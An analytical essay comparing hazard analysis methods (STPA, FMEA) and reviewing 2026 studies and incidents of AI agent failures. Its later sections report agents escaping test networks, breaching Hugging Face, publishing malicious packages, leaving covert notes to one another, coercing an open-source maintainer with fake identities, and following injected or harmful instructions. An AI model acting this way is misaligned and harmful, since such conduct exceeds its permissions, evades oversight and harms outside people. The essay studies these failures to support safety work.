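In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used the same three safety analysis techniques, each on a different system, and wrote down the safety requirements it thought the software should meet.

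| Technique | Share of all listed requirements | Share of requirement types | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Groups using STPA listed about 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA and took about 23% longer. The STPA groups may have needed still more time, because they used nearly all of each two-hour session.

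Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of true answers that someone finds. They had no independent list of correct requirements, so the total was whatever the groups had listed. The three averages also add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement listed under two techniques was counted twice. The figures therefore mostly show that STPA produced longer lists. The share of requirement types is more informative, and STPA's advantage over FMEA is much smaller there. All the results come from nine group reports, three for each technique.

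Sulaman and colleagues found less difference. One researcher had already applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system, and another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA to the same system. According to the researchers' list of matched hazards, the FMEA analyst missed 11 of the 22 hazards found with STPA, and the STPA analyst missed 8 of the 21 found with FMEA.

The interaction hazards are the most relevant to layered models. The percentages that Sulaman and colleagues report imply that there were five, counting the matched ones as the STPA analyst described them. Both analysts found three, and only the STPA analyst found the other two. Leveson's argument predicts this difference, but two hazards are weak evidence, and with one analyst for each method, the difference could easily reflect the people. The three shared hazards also show that an analyst using a component method can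 find interactions.

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on a backup cooling system for used fuel at the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. An existing FMEA covered 27 components and 40 ways they could fail. Koivisto could identify all 40 with STPA and described operators' mistakes in more detail than the existing risk model did, but concluded that STPA offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system is fairly simple, with hand-operated valves and no automated control, so it may have had few surprising interactions. Experts who discussed the results thought the control diagram was the most useful part.

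Mining specialists reached a similar conclusion. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried four risk assessment methods on automated mining equipment, and the methods produced similar information. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the effectiveness of a method based on how people make decisions at 3.96, STPA at 3.83, a general hazard discussion at 3.78 and a version of FMEA at 3.70. They rated STPA the hardest to learn. The small differences in effectiveness mean little, because participants spent only a little over an hour on each method and the researchers had no final survey from one workshop.

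Reports from people who have used STPA on real projects are more favourable. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari found that in some systems STPA had revealed faults that analysts using traditional methods had ignored. Such reports are useful as examples, but people who adopt a new method and find nothing are less likely to publish.

STPA probably helps analysts find some interactions they would otherwise miss, at least in systems with a lot of software. But users of component methods found hazards that the STPA user did not, so the evidence doesn't support abandoning those methods. The comparisons also don't show whether STPA would help someone who already uses a layered model with a good list of interactions, such as the MAESTRO playbook.

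### Time, judgement, probability and another way of dividing

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe STPA as time-consuming in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, and Koivisto found that an ordinary spreadsheet was poorly suited to tracking the links between steps. According to Mylius, two Google engineers who worked part-time on a pilot for five months found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would justify the time they spent, although it is easier to say what an analysis would have prevented after the incidents have happened.

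A smaller system such as the invoice agent needs less work. Its table has four control actions, and the third step involves four questions about each, so a small team could probably answer all 16 in a day or two. Each new control action adds only four questions, whereas each new layer roughly doubles the number of combinations to review.

The number of contexts can grow much faster. A controller that needs to know ten yes-or-no facts before it acts has 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The analyst can usually consider the facts one at a time, because any one of them is enough to make the action unsafe. When an action is harmful only if several facts are true together, the analyst has to consider combinations again, but for one action instead of the whole system.

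Language models may reduce the work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that the models can complete some STPA tasks with high accuracy. But the hazards in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* are a reason to check the models' output, particularly if someone outside the firm can influence the text the models read.

Results also depend on the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that experts' opinions can make the results of any safety analysis, including STPA, inconsistent or biased. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They answer that STPA makes these judgements visible, since every scenario links back to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. This helps reviewers correct a bad judgement, but it helps less with an omission, because a reviewer can follow every link on the page without noticing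 a missing one. A firm that can afford it should have two people do the analysis separately and compare their lists. The large differences between the two analysts' lists in Sulaman and colleagues' study suggest this would be worthwhile, whichever method each person used.

The lack of probabilities is a more serious limitation for some users. Koivisto notes that STPA has no built-in way to rank scenarios, which is a problem for an existing plant whose owner cannot fix everything. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to radiation treatment, also distinguishes STPA from a risk assessment. The invoice firm would have the same problem. STPA could show that an unconfirmed account is dangerous, but the firm would need some idea of how many payments would otherwise go to the wrong account before deciding whether to phone every supplier who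 changes banks.

Defenders of STPA reply that probabilities can mislead. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply the small failure rates of individual parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and it leaves out harms that occur without any part failing. There may also be no data for a new kind of accident. Carlucci and colleagues gave up on estimating the probability of a catastrophic loss of control partly because one has never happened.

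That reply is weaker for invoice fraud, which is common enough for banks and insurers to have records. The firm could use STPA to list scenarios and then estimate the frequency of the few that would cost most. Some analysts already add a risk score to STPA for this purpose. Others combine it with older methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites researchers who recommend using STPA with FMEA for ships.

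STPA also divides a system into parts. Its users arrange controllers in levels, with the greatest authority at the top, so the control diagram looks rather like a layered model. But an unsafe control action in STPA combines a use of authority with the conditions under which it does harm, so the analyst has to describe both together, even if they belong to different layers. The arrows between levels are also labeled, which makes a missing one easier to notice.

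Dividing a system by control can also miss failures. If two components affect each other in a way that nobody thinks of as control or feedback, the diagram may have no arrow between them. In Lin and Zhang's electricity market, the harm comes from the total of all the bids, so an analyst who drew each agent's loop separately could find nothing wrong. To find the harm, the analyst would have to include the market operator or the grid in the diagram, and everyone else's bids in the context of each bid.

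People also change how they work after the diagram is finished. STPA analysts usually model the control structure that the designers intended, which is one reason Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM. If the invoice firm's clerk has begun to approve payments out of habit, an analyst may find out only by watching the clerk work.

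## What happens when parts that passed alone are tested together?

Tests published in 2026 show that AI agents sometimes cause harm when they use a combination of parts that each passed a check alone. How often this happens depends heavily on the model that runs the agent. Most of the tests combine skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. These tests show the limits of reviewing components one at a time. But because two skills usually belong to the same layer, tests that put one model into several kinds of surrounding software are better evidence about failures between layers.

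### How many pairs of skills are risky

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched real skills for the kind of combination described in Spera's theorem. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and wrote a program called SkillReact that searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over the network. The program then compares the results with a list of ten forbidden combinations. For example, a skill that can both read files and send data could leak private documents.

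Of the 1,520 skills, 869 each had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed and form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

That percentage is too high because the search is crude. For example, it can count the phrase "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill uses credentials. When a language model labelled 50 of the skills, its labels agreed with SkillReact's only slightly more than by chance (average kappa of 0.17). Wang and colleagues therefore audited a sample.

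A pair of skills can match more than one forbidden combination. If one skill can read files and passwords and another can send data, the pair matches three: leaking files, stealing passwords, and doing both. The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches. The researchers sampled 200 of these matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each match, and a person then decided whether both capabilities were real and the risk was plausible. Weighted by how common each combination is, 18.2% of the matches were confirmed.

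The 18.2% is a share of flagged matches, not of all pairs of skills. To convert it to a share of pairs, Wang and colleagues assume that a pair's matches are either all genuine or all false. On that assumption, 18.2% of flagged pairs are risky. Since 22.25% of all pairs were flagged, that is 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600. The true share could be higher or lower. The audit implies about 14,400 genuine matches. If each were in a different pair, 6.8% of all pairs would be risky, but if each risky pair had three, only 2.3% would be.

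The 18.2% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The combination of file reading and network access makes up 43% of all matches, and the auditor found only 2 of the 20 matches sampled from it genuine. If the auditor had found 4, the overall figure would have been about 22.5%. The auditor saw the language models' labels before judging the matches and never overruled them on the 159 matches where the models agreed with each other. This could mean that the models were right each time or that the auditor deferred to them.

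Wang and colleagues also propose a checker that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It pools the capabilities of all the installed skills, including the new one, and looks for forbidden combinations that the agent did not have before. It blocks the installation if it finds a severe one, warns about the others, and lists the pairs responsible. The check takes less than a millisecond. Because it pools all the skills, it can also catch a combination spread over three of them.

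The checker could block three or more harmless pairs for every risky one, because at most a quarter of the audit's matches for any severe combination were genuine. It also gives no warning when a new skill offers a second way to do something the agent could already do. It would not catch the forged-email theft, because accepting bank details from an email is not one of the eight capabilities it checks for.

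### The control without skills

A pair of skills may make a harmful act possible without the agent doing it. To see when agents would act, Wang and colleagues chose pairs that could together download a file, save it and run it, as malicious software often does. They asked the agent directly to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the ninth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers also tested six models from other companies, which had no tools and could only agree or refuse in text. Three agreed in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-Max agreed to the whole request only once.

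How the models ranked depended on how the researchers presented the skills. When the trials used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, Sonnet 4.6 attempted something forbidden in 10 of 27 cases and Haiku 4.5 did so in 4.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They ran three trials of each of the six models without tools.

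| Installed skills | Trials in which the model agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Only the first skill of the pair | 12 of 18 |
| Only the second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills at all. They should have complied less often in that condition if combining the skills had caused them to comply, so the request explains their behaviour better than the skills do. The nine-trial results measure how willing each model is to do something dangerous when a user asks for it, and can't count as evidence that combining the skills caused harm.

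The control doesn't refute the broader claim that combinations are dangerous. Skills could still matter by giving an agent the ability to do harm, but these models had no tools, so no skill could change what they could do. The control also left out Haiku 4.5, the Claude model that complied most. A better test would give the agent working tools and leave the harmful step out of the request.

The control raises a doubt about the 4.05%, because many coding agents can already read and save files and use the network through a command line. Installing a risky pair may add little to what such an agent can already do.

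### Three ways for one skill to affect another

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to that better test in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. In June they published SCR-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which one skill's output can influence what an agent does next. They counted a trial as harmful only if something changed in the simulated environment, such as a file's permissions. SCR-Bench covers three mechanisms.

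In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Xie and colleagues built 150 such pairs and ran each five times on nine models. No trial ended in harm with only the finding skill installed, and 1.4% did with only the acting skill. When both were installed and the task used neutral wording, an average of 33.6% of trials ended in harm.

The low baseline is partly a result of the scoring. A trial counts only if the agent uses the second skill on the target the first one found, which an agent with one skill can hardly do. A more informative comparison is with a version in which the researchers told the agent to use both skills in sequence. This raised the average only to 35.9%, so the models that completed the harmful chain mostly did so without explicit instructions.

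In trust transfer, a skill that reviews software endorses a harmful skill, and the agent then decides whether to install it. Xie and colleagues ran 401 trials on each of five models. The average rate of harmful installation rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.89% with it. With the endorsement, four models were at 96.5% or higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 25.2%. The paper's introduction gives the rates as "above 83.89%" on most models, which makes the average look like a minimum. In these trials, unlike the others, the skill awaiting installation is itself harmful. The failure is a mismatch because the agent wrongly assumes that the review is reliable.

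In authorisation confusion, an agent treats advice as permission. Xie and colleagues gave ten models 118 requests for approval, in areas such as finance and personnel. The models approved 15.7% of the risky requests after reading unrelated text, and 27.0% after reading a description of the relevant task. The task description did not come from another skill, so combining skills did not cause that rise. When another skill supplied strongly worded advice, the models approved 34.0%, so the combination added at most 7 percentage points to the effect of relevant context.

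Milder advice had less effect. On the 52 requests that met a stricter standard, models approved 35.1% when given only the task description and 18.4% when another skill reported plain findings. The content of the text mattered more than whether a second skill had produced it.

Xie and colleagues tested five models on all three mechanisms. The last column of the table below gives the approval rate after strong advice, with the rate after unrelated text in brackets.

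| Model | Capability flow | Trust transfer | Risky approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% (8.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% (2.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% (9.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% (10.0%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% (19.4%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful chain under neutral wording, but it installed the harmful skill every time another skill vouched for it. A firm that tested its model on only one mechanism would learn little about the others. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.5 completed the harmful chain in 48.1% of trials, about eleven times the rate of GPT-5.4.

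### Pairs chosen to do harm

In *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues used real skills and working tools. They picked 560 pairs of skills from 4,000 public ones, with 70 pairs for each of eight harms, such as stealing passwords or planting a hidden way back into a computer. The two skills in each pair supplied different abilities that the harm required. They ran each pair in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and counted a success only if the harm took place there.

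In one pair of skills, the first loads a file of settings and passwords, and the second sends data to a web address. One prompt asks the agent to review the file and then use the second skill for an outside check that reports only "pass" or "fail". The agent does harm if it also sends the passwords. With prompts like this one, which hint at how to connect the skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 27.9% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 9.7%. For one of the eight harms, the theft of login keys, GPT-4o-mini had the higher rate, at 42.9% compared with 25.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

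Zhou and colleagues also tried prompts that asked only for an ordinary task, such as listing which settings were missing. The chosen pairs still caused harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. The choice of skills made a difference here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' control, probably because nobody asked for the harm and the agent had real tools, so it mattered what the skills enabled it to do.

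We can infer little from the 17.0% about ordinary users, who don't choose their skills to cause harm. The comparison is also only between pairs, so it doesn't rule out that one skill from a chosen pair, together with the agent's own tools, could have done as much damage as both.

When three security scanners examined the skills in the chosen pairs one at a time, each passed about 98% of them. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, only 43% of skills passed. The two studies tested different sets of skills, but they also applied different standards. The scanners check for signs of malice, whereas SkillReact rejects any skill that can both read files and send data. A stricter check of single skills leaves fewer failures that appear only when skills are combined, but it would also reject many useful skills.

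### From components to layers

These studies are direct evidence against reviewing components one at a time, but only indirect evidence about layers. In the invoice agent, the two skills would both belong to the framework layer, and Chu would probably put both in the ecosystem layer. Someone who reviewed that whole layer would see all the installed skills and could notice that one reads passwords while another sends data. Direct evidence about layers would have to come from testing together parts that a layered review would give to different people.

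The skill studies suggest that a layered review could miss such combinations too, because people in different departments are even less likely to see both halves. But none of these experiments included a layered review. The researchers compared combinations with the results of programs that check one skill at a time, so the experiments don't show what a competent reviewer of a whole layer would have found.

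The differences between models are a clearer cross-layer effect. In SCR-Bench, the same pairs of skills and the same neutral instructions led to harm in 0% of trials with one model and 91.5% with another. Someone who reviews only the skills can't predict the result, because the skills are identical in both cases, and someone who tests the model without those skills may not be able to either.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reversed the arrangement by keeping the model fixed and adding skills. It tested five models on the same harmful requests with and without ordinary, harmless skills. Across three benchmarks, the skills improved the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but increased the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. One model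 refused to microwave a mobile phone until it had a skill with general guidance for household tasks, and then microwaved the phone despite recognising the danger.

Relevance mattered here too, as agents took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests when given skills that suited the task and 43.4% when given randomly chosen ones. Without any skills, the average across the same tests was about 43%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' control, because the models in that control had nothing to carry out, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted actions by agents with tools. A skill's author could review it thoroughly and find no fault, because the harm also requires a harmful request and a model that complies.

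### One model in several harnesses

Engineers often choose a model and its harness, the software around it, separately, so a safety test of one should ideally hold when they change the other.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with web-browsing agents in *Harness Matters*. They ran seven models in six harness configurations on 505 attack tasks, including harmful requests, web pages with hidden instructions and pages with deceptive designs. Each task also had a harmless version. If an agent avoided the harm but failed the harmless version, the researchers excluded the result because the agent had been incapable rather than careful.

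Safety depended on the model, the harness, and the particular pairing of the two. If the model and harness had affected safety independently, differences as large as those Wu and colleagues found would arise by chance less than once in 10^45 experiments.

| Attacks the agent resisted | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvern 2.0 harness | 42.9% | 77.6% |
| Agent-E harness | 83.8% | 75.2% |

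Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 raised resistance by 34.7 percentage points in Skyvern 2.0 but lowered it by 8.6 points in Agent-E. Opus 4.5 was the safest of the seven models on average but came last in Agent-E. An interaction can appear on one scale and not another, as with the invoice agent's misdirected payments, but a reversal like this is an interaction on any scale. No single ranking of models by safety can therefore be right for every harness.

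Agent-E could handle only 61% of the tasks, while Skyvern 2.0 handled 85%. Their scores are not exactly comparable, because Agent-E's come from a smaller and perhaps easier set. Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis under extreme assumptions about the missing tasks and still found the interaction.

Wu and colleagues also found harm on pages with no attack text. One page for choosing courses had a field for a credit card number, and an agent might fill it in simply because the field was there. On one set of tasks, a harness called SeeAct led to unsafe actions 50.0% of the time without attack text and 49.4% of the time with it. They suggest that suspicious wording sometimes alerts the model. Without that warning, the model treats the form as ordinary, the harness carries out the action, and neither checks whether the task needs a card number.

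*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found another reversal, in which the safer model depended on the harness. In the OpenClaw harness, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of trials against GLM-5.2 and 31.2% against MiniMax M3. In the Nanobot harness, they succeeded in 12.6% of trials against GLM-5.2 and 26.8% against MiniMax M3. A buyer who chose MiniMax M3 from the OpenClaw results alone would get the less safe of the two agents on Nanobot.

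In other tests, the harness mattered less. *Trojan Horse* (2026) examines attacks that hide instructions in the code a programming agent works on. Ranked by how often attacks succeeded, the models stayed in the same order in all four harnesses. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded between 27.6% and 29.4% of the time, and attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna between 57.1% and 64.7%. The paper concludes that the model mainly determines an agent's security and the harness only adjusts it. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports that the harness had a modest effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with attacks succeeding 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot.

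The size of the effect probably depends on how different the harnesses are and on the kind of attack. Wu and colleagues chose harnesses with different designs, some of which use a second language model call to interpret the user's goal. The model's strength may also matter, since *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that whether a model does harm on a given task depends more on the harness when the model is stronger. A test of the model alone is therefore useful evidence and sometimes a good guide to the order of risk, but a firm can't know in advance whether its harness is one of the exceptions.

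### Adding memory and infrastructure

Changes in the infrastructure layer can also change how a model behaves after it has passed its tests. To run a model more cheaply, engineers often store its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measures the effect on three small models, partly with harmless requests that look like attacks. The refusal rate for these requests rose by 5.7 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B and fell by 8.6 for Qwen3-4B. The extra refusals made Llama less useful rather than more dangerous, but quantisation changed the behaviour of both models.

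Not every saving has such effects. In its review of earlier work, *SafeStart* (2026) describes quantising a model's weights as close to neutral for most models. However, compressing the stored calculations that a model reuses while it writes can stop it from refusing harmful requests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) concludes that safety evaluations should cover both the model and how engineers run it. If the invoice firm's provider tested the full model and then supplied a compressed one, the test would have been accurate, but the firm would be wrong to assume that it was using the model that was tested.

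Even a test of the right model can miss harm that appears only when the agent acts. In *SafeClawBench* (2026), the model's written responses to some tasks passed a check, but an agent caused harm when it carried out those tasks in a sandbox. The two tests used different prompts, tools and permissions, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the new tests, with 328 cases that involve memory, skills, tools and files passed between agents. In each case, hostile content enters in one task and can do harm in a later, innocent one. Each configuration gets a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stopping attacks earlier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.3 in the Codex CLI harness, where attacks succeeded in 4.0% of cases, and 39.4 in Claude Code, where they succeeded in 16.9%.

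Zhang and colleagues then removed one link of the attack at a time, testing Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code on 279 cases. The complete attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. The success rate fell to 0.4% when the original content was clean, 2.5% when the agent did not keep the content, and 1.8% when the researchers cleaned the memory before the later task. No attack succeeded without the later task. Almost all the harm required every link, so a control at any one of them would have prevented most of it.

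This experiment is strong evidence of propagation, since each attack starts with hostile content. It is weaker evidence of conjunction, because it doesn't show that every link would have passed a review of its own layer. Like the earlier memory-poisoning experiments, it also kept the agent's permissions fixed, here at a permissive setting.

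## What do documented agent incidents show?

Five documented cases from 2025 and 2026 each involved conditions in more than one layer, but in at least two, a competent reviewer of a single layer could have found the problem and prevented the harm. The hardest case for layer-by-layer review is one whose most important settings were chosen deliberately and were normal practice at the time. Replays of two of the incidents also weakened the most obvious explanation, that a model attacked real targets because it mistook them for simulated ones.

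### Anthropic's open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the setup had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations:

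- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

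Anthropic had turned off its usual filters and monitoring for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. It considers this safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The people who set up the tests wrongly assumed that the infrastructure layer provided this containment, which makes the failure a mismatch.

A reviewer of the infrastructure layer could have found the problem by trying to open any public website from a test machine. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that long-established security standards would have prevented the recent testing failures at AI companies. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a separate test by Irregular, in which the machines were again online by mistake, the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked that site. Since models from two developers behaved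 similarly, the setup probably explains much of what happened.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and concludes that none of the four would have happened if the machines had been offline. Removing other conditions would have helped in individual cases. A different company name, for example, would have protected only the victim of Opus 4.7. The research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time.

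### OpenAI's closed network

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test machines had no direct internet access, but the models reached the internet anyway. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

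A technical report OpenAI published in August traces the problem back to the spring. The test machines could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for it. In May, agents in separate runs began using that credential to leave each other notes, which required no software flaw. In late June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the service.

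A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team told them they did not need to stop the test. The service failed on 4 July, and responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the service again. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and credentials that its users had left exposed online.

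The message board resulted from a conjunction of two design choices. Agents shared a credential, which made it easy for them to install software, and OpenAI trained its models to cooperate because that helps with large tasks. The escape was a case of propagation, because it began with flaws in the package service and spread from there.

Reviewers who each examined only one layer could have found some of these problems. An ordinary security review would probably have questioned the shared credential. A reviewer of the model's training could have noticed that in one training run the model increasingly probed its surroundings and sometimes earned rewards for it, as OpenAI found afterwards. No reviewer could have listed the package service's unknown flaws, but one could have limited what a compromised service could reach.

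The alert of 27 June shows a different weakness. The responders had evidence of the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn why it mattered. To understand the evidence, responders needed to know both how the models behaved and what was happening on the network. OpenAI now says that recognising such incidents can take several specialist teams.

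It is uncertain whether removing one condition would have prevented the intrusion. Repairs in early July removed several, but the agents found another way out within days. The test may have been one of the conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were in that group. Removing those 198 tasks would probably have reduced the activity, but nobody has published a test of this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level.

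The public record contains little about the models' motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, unlike a separate report by the evaluation organisation METR.

Each layer contributed something in both companies' cases:

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Disregarded or explained away signs that targets were real | Kept working on unsolved tasks; had learned to probe its surroundings |
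| Data | A fictional company with a real company's name; a document naming a package that did not exist | Tasks that may have been impossible; notes from other agents |
| Framework | A false statement about internet access; no limits on where to search; filters off | Filters off; only brief, general instructions |
| Infrastructure | An internet connection left open by mistake | A shared credential; a package service with unknown flaws |
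| Ecosystem | A testing partner; outside organisations with weak passwords | Exposed user credentials; flaws at Hugging Face |

### Huang's reading

In *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, Huang (2026) applied MAESTRO to both cases in August and found that each involved all seven of its layers. But Huang gives the cases nearly opposite causes. At Anthropic, a mistaken model used a connection someone had left open, while at OpenAI, a model searched for a way out and broke through a working control. Huang concludes that "the threats live in the seams" and that nothing failed inside one layer.

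In Anthropic's case, the main gap between layers was that the prompt said there was no internet access, while the network provided it. Huang argues that someone auditing only the network would have treated the open connection as a routine repair, and someone auditing only the prompt would have treated the false statement as a typo. Another gap appeared when both companies turned off safety filters. Huang accepts that this was necessary to measure the models' capabilities, but thinks the companies should have kept live monitoring that could stop a run.

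If two cases with opposite causes both involve every layer, listing the layers doesn't reveal the cause. Huang partly accepts this and tells readers to look at what each layer contributed rather than at the layer names. Used that way, the layers make a good checklist after an incident, which can keep an investigator from blaming the model and leaving the network unchanged.

Huang's remedies fit poorly with the claim about seams. The first remedy, blocking all outgoing connections by default and testing the block before every run, belongs to the infrastructure layer. Huang says a rule that stops a run when it contacts anything outside its permitted targets would have caught every Anthropic incident at first contact. The seam helps explain why an ordinary mistake did so much damage, but if Huang is right, a network reviewer who made the "routine repair" would have prevented all the incidents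 without knowing what the prompt said or how the model would react.

The rule needs a list of permitted targets, which comes from the design of the test. This was easy in Anthropic's case because the models were supposed to have no internet access. An agent that needs some outside websites is harder to protect, because someone who knows the task has to decide which ones to allow.

Huang also created MAESTRO and knew how both cases had ended. The analysis doesn't show that MAESTRO would have helped anyone find the problems beforehand, or that an investigator without it would have missed them. Anthropic had already identified the mismatch between the prompt and the network in its July report.

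Some of Huang's analysis is now out of date. Huang compared the model in Anthropic's case to "a well-calibrated reasoner" that accepted the simplest explanation of what it saw, but Anthropic's later experiments contradict this for Mythos 5. Huang also wrote that neither company's own test monitoring had detected anything, but OpenAI's later report shows that a monitoring tool had detected related activity weeks earlier and that staff let the test continue.

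### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. This time, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools. They also had the developers' filters switched off.

In 10 of 122 runs of the UK AISI's cyber tests, agents took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs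 within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The near miss came from a combination of choices that were each acceptable by the standards of the time. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but was slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It was also unclear that testers needed to tell a safety-trained model to leave outsiders alone. A network reviewer who followed the usual rules would have approved the connection. The reason to refuse it was in the model layer, where the newest models had become better at finding unintended routes.

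A review of the framework layer would have found one fault, in prompts that wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompts would not have been enough. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the attacks on outsiders, unless the agents had broken out, as OpenAI's did. Live monitoring might have stopped the attacks earlier.

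### What the replays do to mismatch

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. If that belief explains the harm, correcting it should prevent the harm. Anthropic and AISI have both tested this by replaying parts of the incidents with different information, using simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed.

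Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The model said its target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs that the internet was real. But the share of replays in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

Mythos 5 could also identify the evidence when given each piece separately. Anthropic showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about what the models had believed and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

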